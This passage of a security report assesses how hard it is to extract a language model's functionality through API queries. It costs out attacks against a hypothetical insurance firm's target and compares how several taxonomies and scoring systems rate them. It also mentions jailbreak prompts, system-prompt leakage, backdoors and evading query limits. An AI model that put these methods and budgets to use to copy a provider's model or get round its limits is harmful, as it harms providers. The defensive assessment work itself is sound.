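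LoRD replaces some queries with computation, because the attacker can reuse one stored answer from the target to judge many pairs of answers from the surrogate. Liang and colleagues also argue theoretically that covering every possible prompt and answer by imitation would take on the order of V^N_Q × V^N_R queries, where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and N_Q and N_R are the lengths of the prompts and answers in words. LoRD replaces the second factor with a constant, because the surrogate explores the possible answers itself. With a ten-word vocabulary, two-word prompts and three-word answers, imitation would take on the order of 100,000 queries and LoRD 100 times the constant. For a real vocabulary both counts are impossibly large, so an assessor can't use the argument to estimate how many queries an actual attack needs.

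In their experiments, Liang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to copy GPT-3.5-turbo. They sent 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for most of the others, and trained on two A100s, which are older Nvidia processors. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 82.8% of questions correctly and Llama3-8B answered 62.2% before this training. Plain imitation raised Llama3-8B's score to 76.0%, and their method, LoRD, raised it to 78.5%. LoRD also reached its highest score on this test with about 87% fewer queries than imitation did.

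The advantage was smaller on other tasks. For translation from Czech, LoRD scored 0.249 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 0.245 for imitation and 0.313 for the target. In summarisation the methods did not differ statistically. Liang and colleagues suggest that a surrogate with 2.7 billion parameters is enough to copy a narrow skill, but its earlier training must have covered the subject. In one comparison, a surrogate with 30 billion parameters did worse at translating Russian than one with 1.3 billion did at translating German. Query counts as low as 16 or 64 are plausible mainly because the surrogate already had most of the skill.

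LoRD did less well when other researchers tested it. Liu and colleagues gave six attacks the same 1,000-query budget, target and starting surrogate. LoRD's surrogate averaged 57.41% on six benchmarks, against 61.10% for plain imitation and 61.05% for Model Leeching. Its answers were also slightly less similar to the target's than plain imitation's were. Liu and colleagues list one training period for LoRD, whereas Liang and colleagues used 512. If both teams mean the same thing by a period, LoRD may not have trained long enough to work. Even so, an assessor shouldn't assume that a sophisticated method makes extraction cheaper, because plain imitation is easier to run and produced a better copy in this comparison.

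Model Leeching's surrogate was nearly as accurate as the best method's but by far the least similar to the target. The method keeps only the short answer from each reply, so the surrogate learns to solve the task but not to write like the target. An attacker who needs high fidelity would have to choose another method.

### Style or ability

All these estimates assume that training on a model's answers passes on its abilities, but there was good evidence in 2023 that it often didn't. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online, so they didn't have to pay for queries. They used about 50,000 dialogues from one website, 27,000 responses from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

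About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best copy's answers as equal or better, but they were judging style. On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse. Adding more imitation data didn't help. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one copy produced an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

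Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of imitation data, which might be a thousandth of the text a model gets its knowledge from before fine-tuning. They conclude that broad copying would need far more data with far more variety, or a better starting model. Narrow copying was easier, and when they trained only on the 6,000 generated factual questions, accuracy on that kind of question rose quickly towards ChatGPT's.

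Work since 2025 makes imitation look more powerful, at least for reasoning. *s1* needed only about 1,000 reasoning traces to produce a model whose accuracy improved as it spent longer on a problem. *The Distillation Game* trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model answered 0.76% correctly before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on the commercial models' traces.

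That is a huge gain, though the near-zero starting score on school maths may partly mean that the untrained model didn't present its answers in the form the test expected. On MATH, a harder set, the traces helped much less. Training on questions and answers alone raised the model's score from 1.01% to 11.25%, and adding traces raised it to between 12.09% and 16.33%. A small surrogate can learn from a better model how to work through easy problems and still be unable to solve hard ones.

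The number of traces needed depends on their quality. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that two open models trained on 100,000 traces from the researchers' own very large model consistently beat counterparts trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers were promoting their own model's traces, but other results also suggest that the number of traces alone predicts little about performance. On two benchmarks in *Z1* (2025), a model trained on 17,000 traces came within six points of one trained on 800,000, and it beat that model on a third. The two models had different teachers, so the comparison is loose.

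Very small sets also have limits, since a thousand traces can improve a model at the tasks they cover but leave it poor at everything else. The same table lists a 7-billion-parameter version of s1, trained on 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. It scored 79.2 on one benchmark, compared with 68.6 for an ordinary coding model of the same size, but did worse than that model on the other three, including one where it scored 4.7 against 20.3.

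The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to. Gudibande and colleagues found that a better starting model helped more than additional imitation data, and the s1 researchers started with a far better one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already about as good at maths as a model more than twice its size. They also trained it on reasoning traces instead of the ordinary chat replies used for the earlier copies, and they aimed at reasoning problems, whereas Gudibande and colleagues tried to copy everything ChatGPT could do. The warning about style still applies to an attacker who wants a broad copy or the target's factual knowledge. For an attacker who wants a narrow skill and has a strong open model to build on, the 2023 paper now makes extraction look harder than it is.

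The threat model should name the open model the attacker starts from, because the estimate changes whenever a better one appears. Training on the same 20,000 replies might have produced an unusable complaint handler in 2023 and a good one today. But more of that success would come from the open model, so the success test should include that model's score before training as one of the baselines.

### Adding up the cost

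The total cost of an attempt is

C = N × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + H × r + W

Here N is the number of queries, t_in and t_out are the average numbers of tokens in a prompt and a reply, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. H is the number of GPU-hours, r is the hourly rate and W is the cost of labour. Prices change often, so the assessor should look them up and date the estimate. The examples below assume list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and a rate of $3 per GPU-hour.

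The first example is a small attack of 100,000 exchanges, with prompts of 500 tokens and replies of 300. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, each prompt costs $0.002 and each reply $0.006. One exchange costs $0.008, so all of them cost $800. If one query in six fails and the provider still charges for it, the attacker needs 120,000 queries to get 100,000 usable replies, and the bill rises to $960.

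A common rule of thumb gives the computing cost: training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The small attack yields 80 million tokens. One pass over them with a surrogate of 8 billion parameters takes

6 × 8 billion × 80 million ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum, can complete one pass in less than three hours for about $8. Ten trial runs of five passes each would cost around $400.

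Labour costs far more than either. If two engineers each work on the attack for 20 days at $600 a day, their time costs $24,000, which is thirty times the $800 for queries. Headline figures such as Model Leeching's $50 are accurate API bills, but they leave out labour. An assessor who quotes one as the cost of the attack is assuming that labour is free. That may be nearly true for a hobbyist or a student, which is one reason to record who the attacker is.

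At a larger scale, queries can become the largest expense. Suppose an attacker collects 10 million exchanges to get a broad set of reasoning traces, with prompts of 1,000 tokens and replies of 2,000. Each exchange now costs $0.004 for the prompt and $0.04 for the reply, for a total of $440,000. That is 550 times the cost of the small attack, because there are 100 times as many exchanges and each costs 5.5 times as much. One training pass over the 30 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter surrogate takes about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $12,000. Five engineers working 125 days each at the same daily rate would add $375,000.

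Queries are now the largest expense, and the whole attempt costs over $800,000. That might be a minor expense for a company that develops its own language models, but a student can't pay it. If the assessor gives both attacks the same level because both are "model extraction through an API", that level will be badly wrong for one of them.

The formula gives the cost of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of meeting the success test, an attacker who keeps trying will need two attempts on average. The total cost doesn't double, because the attacker can reuse the replies already collected and repeat only the training and some of the labour. Relative to the first attempt, a retry costs more in the small attack, where most of the money goes on labour, than in the large one, where over half goes on replies.

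Reply length needs a careful estimate because output tokens account for $400,000 of the $440,000. If a provider charges for hidden reasoning, t_out has to include those tokens. If 1,700 of the 2,000 output tokens in each reply were hidden, the attacker would still pay $440,000 but would receive only 300 tokens per reply, without the reasoning that makes traces so useful for training.

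## Choosing low, medium or high: how published taxonomies decide

After estimating the staff, data and money an attack takes, an assessor has to turn that estimate into a level. The insurance firm needs two engineers who have fine-tuned models before, about a month, and 20,000 replies from the target model. Published schemes would put this attack at different levels because they define the levels differently and rate different things. Some widely used catalogues don't rate difficulty at all.

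### How the Waikato taxonomy defines its levels

Zahid and colleagues, at the University of Waikato and Deakin University, published their taxonomy of fifty attacks on language models in August 2025. They kept 60 of the 1,542 articles their literature search found and added ten by hand. Of the fifty attacks, 39 target a model directly and 11 target the infrastructure around it, such as servers and networks.

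They give each attack one of three complexity levels:

- Low: the attacker uses a single step, such as a simple malicious prompt, or needs less expertise, or doesn't need internal knowledge of the model or infrastructure.
- Medium: the attacker performs several steps in sequence, without very specialised techniques or tools.
- High: the attacker uses specialised or advanced skills, methods or tools, or needs in-depth knowledge of the model or infrastructure.

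These definitions overlap because of the word "or". The insurance firm needs no internal knowledge of the target, which is enough for "low". It also performs several steps with ordinary tools, which fits "medium". Anyone who considers fine-tuning a specialised skill could also rate the attack "high".

Zahid and colleagues also rate each attack on required skills, knowledge of the model or infrastructure, and ease of exploitation. Confusingly, a "high" rating for ease of exploitation means that the attack is hard. In the "stop and roll" attack, for example, someone presses a chatbot's stop button so that the system can't withdraw a forbidden answer. Zahid and colleagues call this attack simple and rate its ease of exploitation "low".

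The taxonomy doesn't include a rule for combining the three criteria into one level. The median of the three ratings matches the published level for 49 of the 50 attacks, so the levels were probably assigned in a similar way. The exception is the dataset backdoor, in which an attacker plants poisoned training data in an open-source library. Its ratings are two lows and a medium, but its overall level is medium because the attack takes several steps. The adversarial prompt attack has the same mix of ratings and is low overall.

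### What it says about extraction

The taxonomy includes three extraction attacks. It rates model theft and "model gradient" attacks high on every criterion, and training-data extraction low on every criterion.

Zahid and colleagues rate training-data extraction low because an attacker can do it in a single step with only black-box access. "Single step" understates the work, since the demonstration they cite, Carlini and colleagues' attack on GPT-2, took many queries. The taxonomy has a separate entry for "data leakage", which can use the same techniques. Zahid and colleagues rate that attack medium and write that it requires "advanced expertise".

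They rate model gradient attacks high because the attacker needs an in-depth understanding of the model and its infrastructure. They cite a paper on services that explain their predictions using gradients, which measure how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the output. The insurance firm receives only text, so this rating doesn't apply to its attack.

Zahid and colleagues describe both model theft and training-data extraction as black-box attacks. But they rate knowledge of the model or infrastructure "high" for model theft and "low" for training-data extraction.

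### Is "high" right for model theft?

Zahid and colleagues rate model theft "high", arguing that it requires "extensive knowledge of LLMs" because the attacker has to perform several steps. They cite the Model Leeching paper, and the steps are that attack's four phases in the same order. But in that paper, Birch and colleagues assumed a weak attacker with no knowledge of the target, and they presented the attack as cheap and applicable to any language model with a public API.

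The same paper explains why the Waikato entry seems to describe two attacks at once. Birch and colleagues first define extraction in general as deriving the target's architecture, parameters and hyperparameters, but their experiment was functional extraction. Zahid and colleagues repeat the general definition almost word for word.

"Extensive knowledge of LLMs" is general expertise, so it belongs under skills, and the entry for knowledge of the target should be low. If the overall level is the median of the three entries, model theft keeps its high rating only if skills and ease of exploitation are both high.

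A "high" rating for ease of exploitation is hard to justify when the provider tolerates the traffic, because a script can collect the answers in a couple of days and the attacker can download the surrogate and the training software. If the assessor enters "low" here as well, the middle entry is low no matter how much skill the attack needs. Judging by the dataset backdoor, Zahid and colleagues would probably still call the attack medium because it takes several steps.

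The skills entry depends on whether fine-tuning counts as specialised, and the taxonomy is inconsistent about this. In the pre-trained backdoor attack, the attacker controls a language model's entire training, then offers the model to other people with a hidden flaw. Zahid and colleagues rate this attack low and say it takes no specific expertise. They say the fine-tuned backdoor requires skill in model training, but they rate it medium in the text and high in the table. If an attacker can train a malicious model without special expertise, the insurance firm's engineers don't need special expertise to fine-tune an open model on 20,000 replies.

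By the taxonomy's own wording, then, the firm's attack is medium, since it takes several steps and no very specialised tools.

Model theft could still reasonably be rated "high". The medium level already includes "Do Anything Now" prompts, which use role-play to make a chatbot ignore its rules, and prompts padded with distracting text. Building a dataset, training a model on it and checking the result takes much more work than either. The high level includes system prompt leakage, which Zahid and colleagues say an attacker can achieve by trying different instructions. If that is rated "high", model theft probably should be too.

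The "high" rating also makes more sense for some attackers than for others. Zahid and colleagues were writing about education, and the attackers they mention include disgruntled students and "script kiddies", novices out for recognition. Most of these people would find copying a model hard because they have never fine-tuned one. "High" is also right for an attacker who wants everything the target can do, including its factual knowledge, since that would take far more data than copying one skill. But the entry doesn't specify either kind of attacker, and the example it cites is a copy of one skill for $50 in API fees.

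Ready-made tools also affect how much skill an attacker needs. Zahid and colleagues note that an attacker who buys ransomware as a service needs far less skill, and state that their assessment assumes an attacker working independently. They don't say this about model theft. An attacker who had to write the training software from scratch would need advanced skills, but nobody has to do that now.

On balance, "medium" is the better rating for a narrow copy made by people with some experience, and "high" is better for a broad copy or for parameter recovery.

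### Where its text and table disagree

Anyone quoting the taxonomy should check both the written explanation and the table, because they give different levels for three of the fifty attacks.

| Attack | Level in the text | Level in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset poisoning: adding harmful or biased content to a specialised dataset | Medium | Low |
| Fine-tuning poisoning: adding harmful data when a developer adapts a model | High | Medium |
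| Fine-tuned backdoor: altering a model so that hidden triggers change its output | Medium | High |

The rating in the text is higher than the one in the table for two of these attacks and lower for the third, so a reader can't correct the table by shifting every rating in the same direction. For dataset poisoning, the table has "low" for all three criteria. The text has "medium" and at least gives a reason, which is that the attacker must understand how people select data for that field.

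Model theft is rated high in both places, so this inconsistency doesn't affect it. But if the same researchers can give one attack two adjacent levels, a one-level difference between their taxonomy and another is weak evidence of a real disagreement.

### RAND's guide

RAND explains its rating of "Low-Moderate" but doesn't define the levels. Without limits on the rate of queries, an attacker can train a copy on thousands of answers for a fraction of what the original cost. Complex outputs are harder to copy, and RAND's examples include multimodal embeddings (lists of numbers that represent images, sounds or text) and the actions of models that control machines. RAND still considers extraction feasible in these cases with modern distillation and imitation learning.

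The entry's main example of an easy target is a language model, so RAND evidently doesn't count ordinary text as a complex output. This is fair for the insurance firm, whose surrogate has to choose one of three decisions and write a letter, but less convincing for a model that writes long programs or works through unfamiliar legal problems.

"A fraction of the original cost" is also a poor guide to difficulty, because it compares the cost of the copy with the cost of developing the target, not with the attacker's budget. The large attack, estimated earlier at over $800,000, would cost far less than developing a leading model, but most individuals and small firms still couldn't afford it.

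RAND doesn't explain which conditions make the attack's rating low and which make it moderate. For the insurance firm, "moderate" seems right, because the limit of 2,000 queries a day delays the attack by more than a week but doesn't prevent it.

The entry separately rates the consequences of the attack as "high". These include lost intellectual property and revenue, damage to the company's reputation, and trouble attracting staff or investors. Anyone who quotes RAND's "high" rating for model extraction without saying that it refers to consequences will give readers the opposite of RAND's view on difficulty.

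### RAND's scores for different attackers

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights more usefully gives a separate score for each type of attacker. Nevo and colleagues define five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and estimate how likely one operation at each level is to succeed. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20% to 5 for a chance above 80%.

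They use "model extraction" to mean working out the weights from the model's answers, which this report calls parameter recovery. Their "model distillation" is what this report calls functional extraction.

| Level | Typical operation | Parameter recovery | Functional extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
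| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | 1 | 2 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | 2 | 2 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | 3 | 3 |

The table gives a professional with $10,000 at most a 20% chance of functional extraction, which at first seems hard to believe because Birch and colleagues copied a skill from ChatGPT for $50. The estimate also seems to conflict with RAND's own guide. Strong defences can't explain the low estimate, because Nevo and colleagues assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic, widely available security.

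The main reason is that Nevo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it directly helps the attacker steal the model's weights. A surrogate that can pick answers out of short passages doesn't help anyone get ChatGPT's weights. They do say that attacks of this kind can provide the weights "or a functional equivalent", so a surrogate that could replace the whole target would presumably count, but that is a far more ambitious goal than copying one skill.

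Their scores also include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the costs and risks. A technically easy attack can therefore score a 1 because it is unattractive, which is a good reason not to convert the scores into complexity levels.

The capacity levels suit break-ins better than copying. Up to OC3, Nevo and colleagues describe outside attackers by their experience in information security, but functional extraction mostly takes experience in machine learning. Ten expert hackers who have never trained a model might do worse than the insurance firm's two engineers. By headcount, the firm is above OC2 and far below OC3. The $800,000 attack, with five engineers working for 125 days each, fits OC3 better. If its goal were to replace the whole target model, its chance of success in the table would be 20–40%.

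The scores for parameter recovery don't show how much the experts disagreed. Nevo and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranged from thinking the attack very easy to thinking it obviously infeasible. They describe each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. When opinion is this divided, few of the experts may have chosen the published score themselves.

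Both camps have reasonable arguments. Every answer a model gives carries some information about its weights, and researchers have already recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. Nevo and colleagues give an example from mobile phones, where attackers recovered a secret key by running an authentication algorithm repeatedly, although its designers had tried to prevent this. Nobody designed current AI architectures to resist this kind of attack. On the other side, a phone's key is tiny compared with a language model, and an attacker who needs an enormous number of queries is likely to attract attention. It is also unclear whether recovering only part of the weights would help the attacker.

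Each score applies to a single attempt, so a score of 1 offers little reassurance to a developer whose model many groups might try to copy. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The probability would be lower if the groups all tended to fail for the same reason.

These scores affect which defences the report recommends. Nevo and colleagues start by assigning each defence to the lowest security level whose corresponding attackers score above 1, then adjust the result after consulting experts. They first recommend limiting the number of queries per set of credentials at their third security level, which is meant to stop OC3 attackers, the first group to score 2 for functional extraction. If the experts had judged OC2 attackers slightly more capable, the same method would have pointed to query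 limits one level earlier. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the framework to the theft of research ideas, again with five levels of attacker.

### Catalogues that record something else

MITRE ATLAS does not state the skill, cost or difficulty of model extraction. Its entry *Extract AI Model* (AML.T0024.002) describes functional extraction and gives a motive, avoiding payment for each query. The parent entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, also covers leaks of training data, so an assessor should cite the narrower one.

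ATLAS records the maturity of techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that helps users prioritise emerging and mature threats. Two third-party copies of the data, insidejob's *Extract AI Model* and PromptRiskDB, both list the technique as "realized", which insidejob explains as observed in real attacks. The label shows that someone has tried the attack outside a laboratory, but not that it is easy, since it could apply to a technique used once by a well-funded company or every week by hundreds of amateurs.

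OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. The 2023 edition had an entry for model theft, which covered both stolen files and copying through queries. The 2025 edition has no separate entry and discusses extraction under "unbounded consumption", where an application lets users make excessive requests. The list doesn't rate difficulty, so an assessor can't conclude from this change that extraction has become harder. The change can also make extraction easy to overlook. Zahid and colleagues, for example, cite the 2025 list but describe unbounded consumption only as a way to overload a service or run up its costs.

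CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue, covers attack patterns against software in general. Its template has a field for the resources an attack requires and another for the skills, which are given a level and a description. This format works well for extraction, even if the assessor uses a different scheme. For the insurance firm, the skills field could contain "Medium: experience of fine-tuning open models", and the resources field could list 20,000 real complaints and a week of rented processors. A reader could then see that the firm's advantage comes as much from its data as from its engineers.

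### Why the levels differ

Applying both schemes to the same attack removes most of the gap between "high" and "low to moderate". Suppose the insurance firm faces no query limits. It knows nothing about the target's internals and can collect the answers easily, so the attack is low or medium under the Waikato criteria, close to RAND's rating of low to moderate.

If the attacker wants to copy everything the target can do, the Waikato definitions support "high", because managing such a large and varied training effort takes specialised skill. RAND's "low" would be hard to defend here, because it is based on collecting thousands of examples, and a broad copy would need far more.

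The taxonomies still disagree about ordinary machine-learning expertise. Zahid and colleagues treat it as a serious obstacle, while RAND treats distillation as an available technique that makes extraction feasible. Both can be right, because fine-tuning is routine at a software company but beyond most students. Fine-tuning is also getting easier as tools improve, so a difficulty rating from 2023 may already be too high. Nevo and colleagues mark both of their extraction attacks as ones whose nature could change very rapidly.

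For this reason, an assessor should give the level with the attacker, the date and the part of the definition that decided it. The insurance firm's rating could read "Medium, October 2026, for two engineers with fine-tuning experience; several steps, no specialised tools, no knowledge of the target's internals." A reader who thinks fine-tuning is specialised can see which part of the rating they disagree with and change it to "high".

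| Scheme | Object rated | Criterion | Result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahid and colleagues, model theft | Copy through black-box queries; the definition also mentions architecture and parameters | Skills, knowledge, ease of exploitation | High | Several steps that need extensive knowledge of language models |
| Zahid and colleagues, model gradient | Copy made using gradients | Same | High | In-depth understanding of model and infrastructure |
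| Zahid and colleagues, training-data extraction | Memorised training text | Same | Low | Single step with black-box access |
| RAND, AI security guide | Copy of the model's functionality | Difficulty without safeguards; levels not defined | Low to moderate | Relatively easy without access controls or query limits; harder for complex outputs |
| Nevo and colleagues, "model extraction" | Weights worked out from answers | Chance that one operation succeeds, by attacker level | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Answers carry information about weights, but there are very many weights |
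| Nevo and colleagues, "model distillation" | New model that mimics the target | Same | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | Avoids having to recover the weights themselves |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Functional copy of a private model | Maturity | "Realized" | Observed in real attacks |
| OWASP list for language models | Model theft in 2023; part of "unbounded consumption" in 2025 | Inclusion among ten major risks | No difficulty level | None for difficulty |
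| CAPEC | Attack patterns against software in general | Separate fields for skills and resources | Format only; no extraction rating used here | None for extraction |

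## Turning difficulty into a score: CVSS, DREAD, OWASP and attack potential

Many security teams want a numerical score as well as a level such as "medium", so that they can rank extraction against hundreds of other weaknesses. An assessor rates the attack on several factors and combines the ratings with a fixed formula. Most scoring systems measure severity or risk, so two assessors who agree on how hard an attack is can still publish different scores if they disagree about the harm. Of the systems described here, only attack potential, which comes from the Common Criteria standard for certifying security products, scores difficulty alone.

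### CVSS 3.1

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry's usual way of rating software flaws, and FIRST, a forum of incident-response teams, maintains it. An assessor picks a value for each of eight factors, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. Version 4.0 is the newest, but *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) describes version 3.1 as still the most used.

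One of the eight factors is attack complexity, which is either low or high. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, which collects the definitions from successive versions, gives the version 3 meaning as conditions beyond the attacker's control that must exist for the attack to work. A flaw that can be exploited only during a brief moment that the attacker can't predict therefore has high complexity. The rating doesn't measure skill, so an exploit that works every time has low complexity even if only a few people in the world could write it.

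For the insurance firm, "low" is the natural choice, because the API returns an answer every time the firm sends a complaint. The firm controls both the engineers' experience and the week of rented processors, so neither counts.

An assessor could still argue for "high". A provider that closes accounts unpredictably would be a better reason than the effort of collecting 20,000 answers. Under the fuller wording, which Google Cloud reproduces in its documentation, a high-complexity attack can't be accomplished at will and takes "some measurable amount of effort in preparation or execution". Collecting the answers does take measurable effort, but this wording only explains what it means for an attack to depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, so effort alone shouldn't be enough.

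System configuration doesn't count towards attack complexity either. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 explains that the definition no longer mentions it. If parameter recovery works only where the API returns token scores, for example, the assessor should score a deployment that returns them, and shouldn't call the attack complex because other deployments don't.

The formula has two parts, which NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out. The first is exploitability:

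Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector, AC the attack complexity, PR the privileges the attacker needs, and UI whether another user has to do something. For an attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no other user, AV, PR and UI are all 0.85. Exploitability is then 3.89 if complexity is low (AC = 0.77) and 2.22 if it is high (AC = 0.44).

The second part is impact. It starts from the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each of which is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high:

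ISC = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If the attack causes a high loss of confidentiality and nothing else, ISC is 0.56. The next step depends on scope, which is "changed" if the attack on one component also harms something beyond it. With changed scope,

Impact = 7.52 × (ISC − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISC − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.99

The score is 1.08 times the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

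- Low complexity: 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6
- High complexity: 1.08 × (3.99 + 2.22) = 6.71, which rounds up to 6.8

Changing the complexity therefore moves the score by 1.8 points and the label from high to medium.

Assessors could disagree even more about the other factors. Changed scope is hard to justify for the insurance firm, because its surrogate model harms the target's owner without compromising any other system. With unchanged scope, impact is 6.42 × ISC, and the factor of 1.08 disappears. Mansour Bahar and Wazan print the 1.08 in their unchanged-scope formula too, so it is safer to use NIST's version. The firm also needs a paid account, which some assessors would count as low privileges. It copies only how the target handles home-insurance complaints, which might be a low loss of confidentiality.

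| Assumptions | Score with low complexity | Score with high complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Changed scope, no privileges, high confidentiality loss | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Unchanged scope, no privileges, high confidentiality loss | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Unchanged scope, low privileges, high confidentiality loss | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Unchanged scope, low privileges, low confidentiality loss | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Every row could describe the same two engineers doing the same work. Even if the assessor keeps complexity at "low", the score can be anywhere from 4.3 to 8.6, so a reader can't infer the difficulty from a CVSS score. It is better to look at the vector, the string of letters that records the assessor's choices, where AC:L means low complexity and AC:H means high.

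### What CVSS 4.0 changed

In version 4.0, attack complexity now covers the measurable actions an attacker must take to evade or circumvent built-in security, according to CERT/CC. A separate factor, attack requirements, covers conditions that arise from how a system is deployed and run. Unlike built-in security, these conditions aren't mainly meant to stop attacks, according to the specification as quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a software library.

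This suits extraction better, because providers do use security measures against it. The insurance firm stays within its limit of 2,000 queries a day and doesn't have to evade anything, so its attack has low complexity. A rival that wanted the same 20,000 answers in one day would have to get round the limit, so its attack would have high complexity. The value now depends on the safeguards field of the threat model. Query limits are a borderline case, since a provider may set them to protect its servers from overload rather than to prevent copying. An assessor could then reasonably record the limit as an attack requirement.

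Neither version accounts for the attacker's skill or money. An attack gets the same complexity value whether the attacker is someone who has never trained a model or a team of specialists. The small and large attacks costed earlier also get the same value if both have to evade the same safeguards. Neither version has a value for a moderately hard attack. Version 2 had one, for access conditions that were "somewhat specialized", but FIRST dropped it in version 3.

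Version 4.0 also removes scope. The Eclipse Foundation explains that assessors instead consider the effects on a "subsequent system", meaning one other than the system under attack. The insurance firm's attack would have no such effects, which settles one of the disagreements in the table above. Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?* notes that version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a lookup model, so an assessor can't adapt the sums above and needs a calculator. Anyone comparing two CVSS scores should first check that both use the same version.

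### DREAD

Microsoft developed DREAD as a quick way to rank threats. An assessor scores five factors, usually out of 10, and takes the average:

Score = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

Reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability concern the attacker's effort. A high score on these means that the attack is easy, which is the reverse of a complexity rating.

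Zahid and colleagues used DREAD to judge how serious each attack in their taxonomy would be for education. They chose it because it is easy to apply and, in their view, its factors are independent of one another. They gave model theft 10 for damage, 10 for affected users and 5 for each of the three effort factors. The average is 7, which is rated "high". They acknowledge that their scores are subjective.

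The average is not very sensitive to difficulty, because the two tens for harm contribute 4 points regardless of effort. If another assessor thinks model theft is much easier and raises the three effort factors to 7.5, the score becomes 8.5, which is still "high". If a third assessor thinks the attack is almost impossible and gives each effort factor a 1, the score is 4.6. That is a medium risk on the bands that Mansour Bahar and Wazan use for DREAD, where medium runs from 4 up to 7.

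The three scores of 5 put model theft in the middle of the scale for ease, which is a little surprising given the taxonomy's "high" complexity rating. If that rating is right, the effort factors should probably be below 5. If each were 2.5, the overall average would be 5.5.

Discoverability is the hardest factor to apply to extraction. For ordinary software, it measures how easily an attacker could find the flaw. A model that answers questions through an API has no hidden flaw to find, because anyone familiar with distillation knows that the answers can be used for training. On that reading, discoverability should be 10, which would raise the score for model theft from 7 to 8. An assessor who uses DREAD should at least publish the five numbers, so that readers can average the three effort factors separately.

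### OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP defines risk as likelihood times impact. The assessor averages eight likelihood factors and a set of impact factors, converts each average to low, medium or high, and then looks up the combined risk level in a table instead of multiplying them. For example, high likelihood and medium impact give a high risk.

Four of the likelihood factors describe the likely attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and group size. The other four describe how easy the weakness is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is and how likely the defender is to detect an attack. Skill causes the most confusion because it could mean the skill that the attack requires, which should lower the risk when it is high, or the skill that the attackers have, which should raise it.

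The original method uses the second meaning. OWASP asks assessors how technically skilled the group of attackers is and gives a group with no technical skills a 1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Editors of its wiki argued about this. OWASP's *User contributions* records a May 2018 edit that reversed the scale, so that the least skill scored 9 and the most scored 1. On the OWASP discussion page, under the heading "Stop Edit War", a commenter objects that the factor describes the expected attackers, not the skill they need. The objection is convincing, because the method also tells assessors to assume the worst-case attacker, and a more skilled attacker is worse.

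The direction of the skill scale can change the result. Suppose an assessor gives the insurance firm 6 for skill, 7 for motive, 7 for opportunity and 5 for size, then scores the weakness 7, 5, 6 and 5. The eight numbers average 6.0, the minimum for a high likelihood. If the skill scale runs the other way, the same engineers get about 4 for skill, which lowers the average to 5.75 and the likelihood to medium. With a medium impact, the overall risk then drops from high to medium.

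Mansour Bahar and Wazan define the skill factor as how much expertise an attack needs, but in their scoring, needing more expertise raises an attack's risk score when it should lower it. The "Do Anything Now" role-play prompt gets 4 for skill, while several attacks that plant hidden behaviour during training get 8. The effect is small, because skill is one of eight factors and a four-point difference changes the likelihood by only half a point.

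An assessor using the OWASP method should record the difficulty of extraction under ease of exploitation and use the skill factor only to rate the people who might attempt it. The skill value would then be low for a provider worried mainly about students and high for one worried about rival AI companies.

### Attack potential

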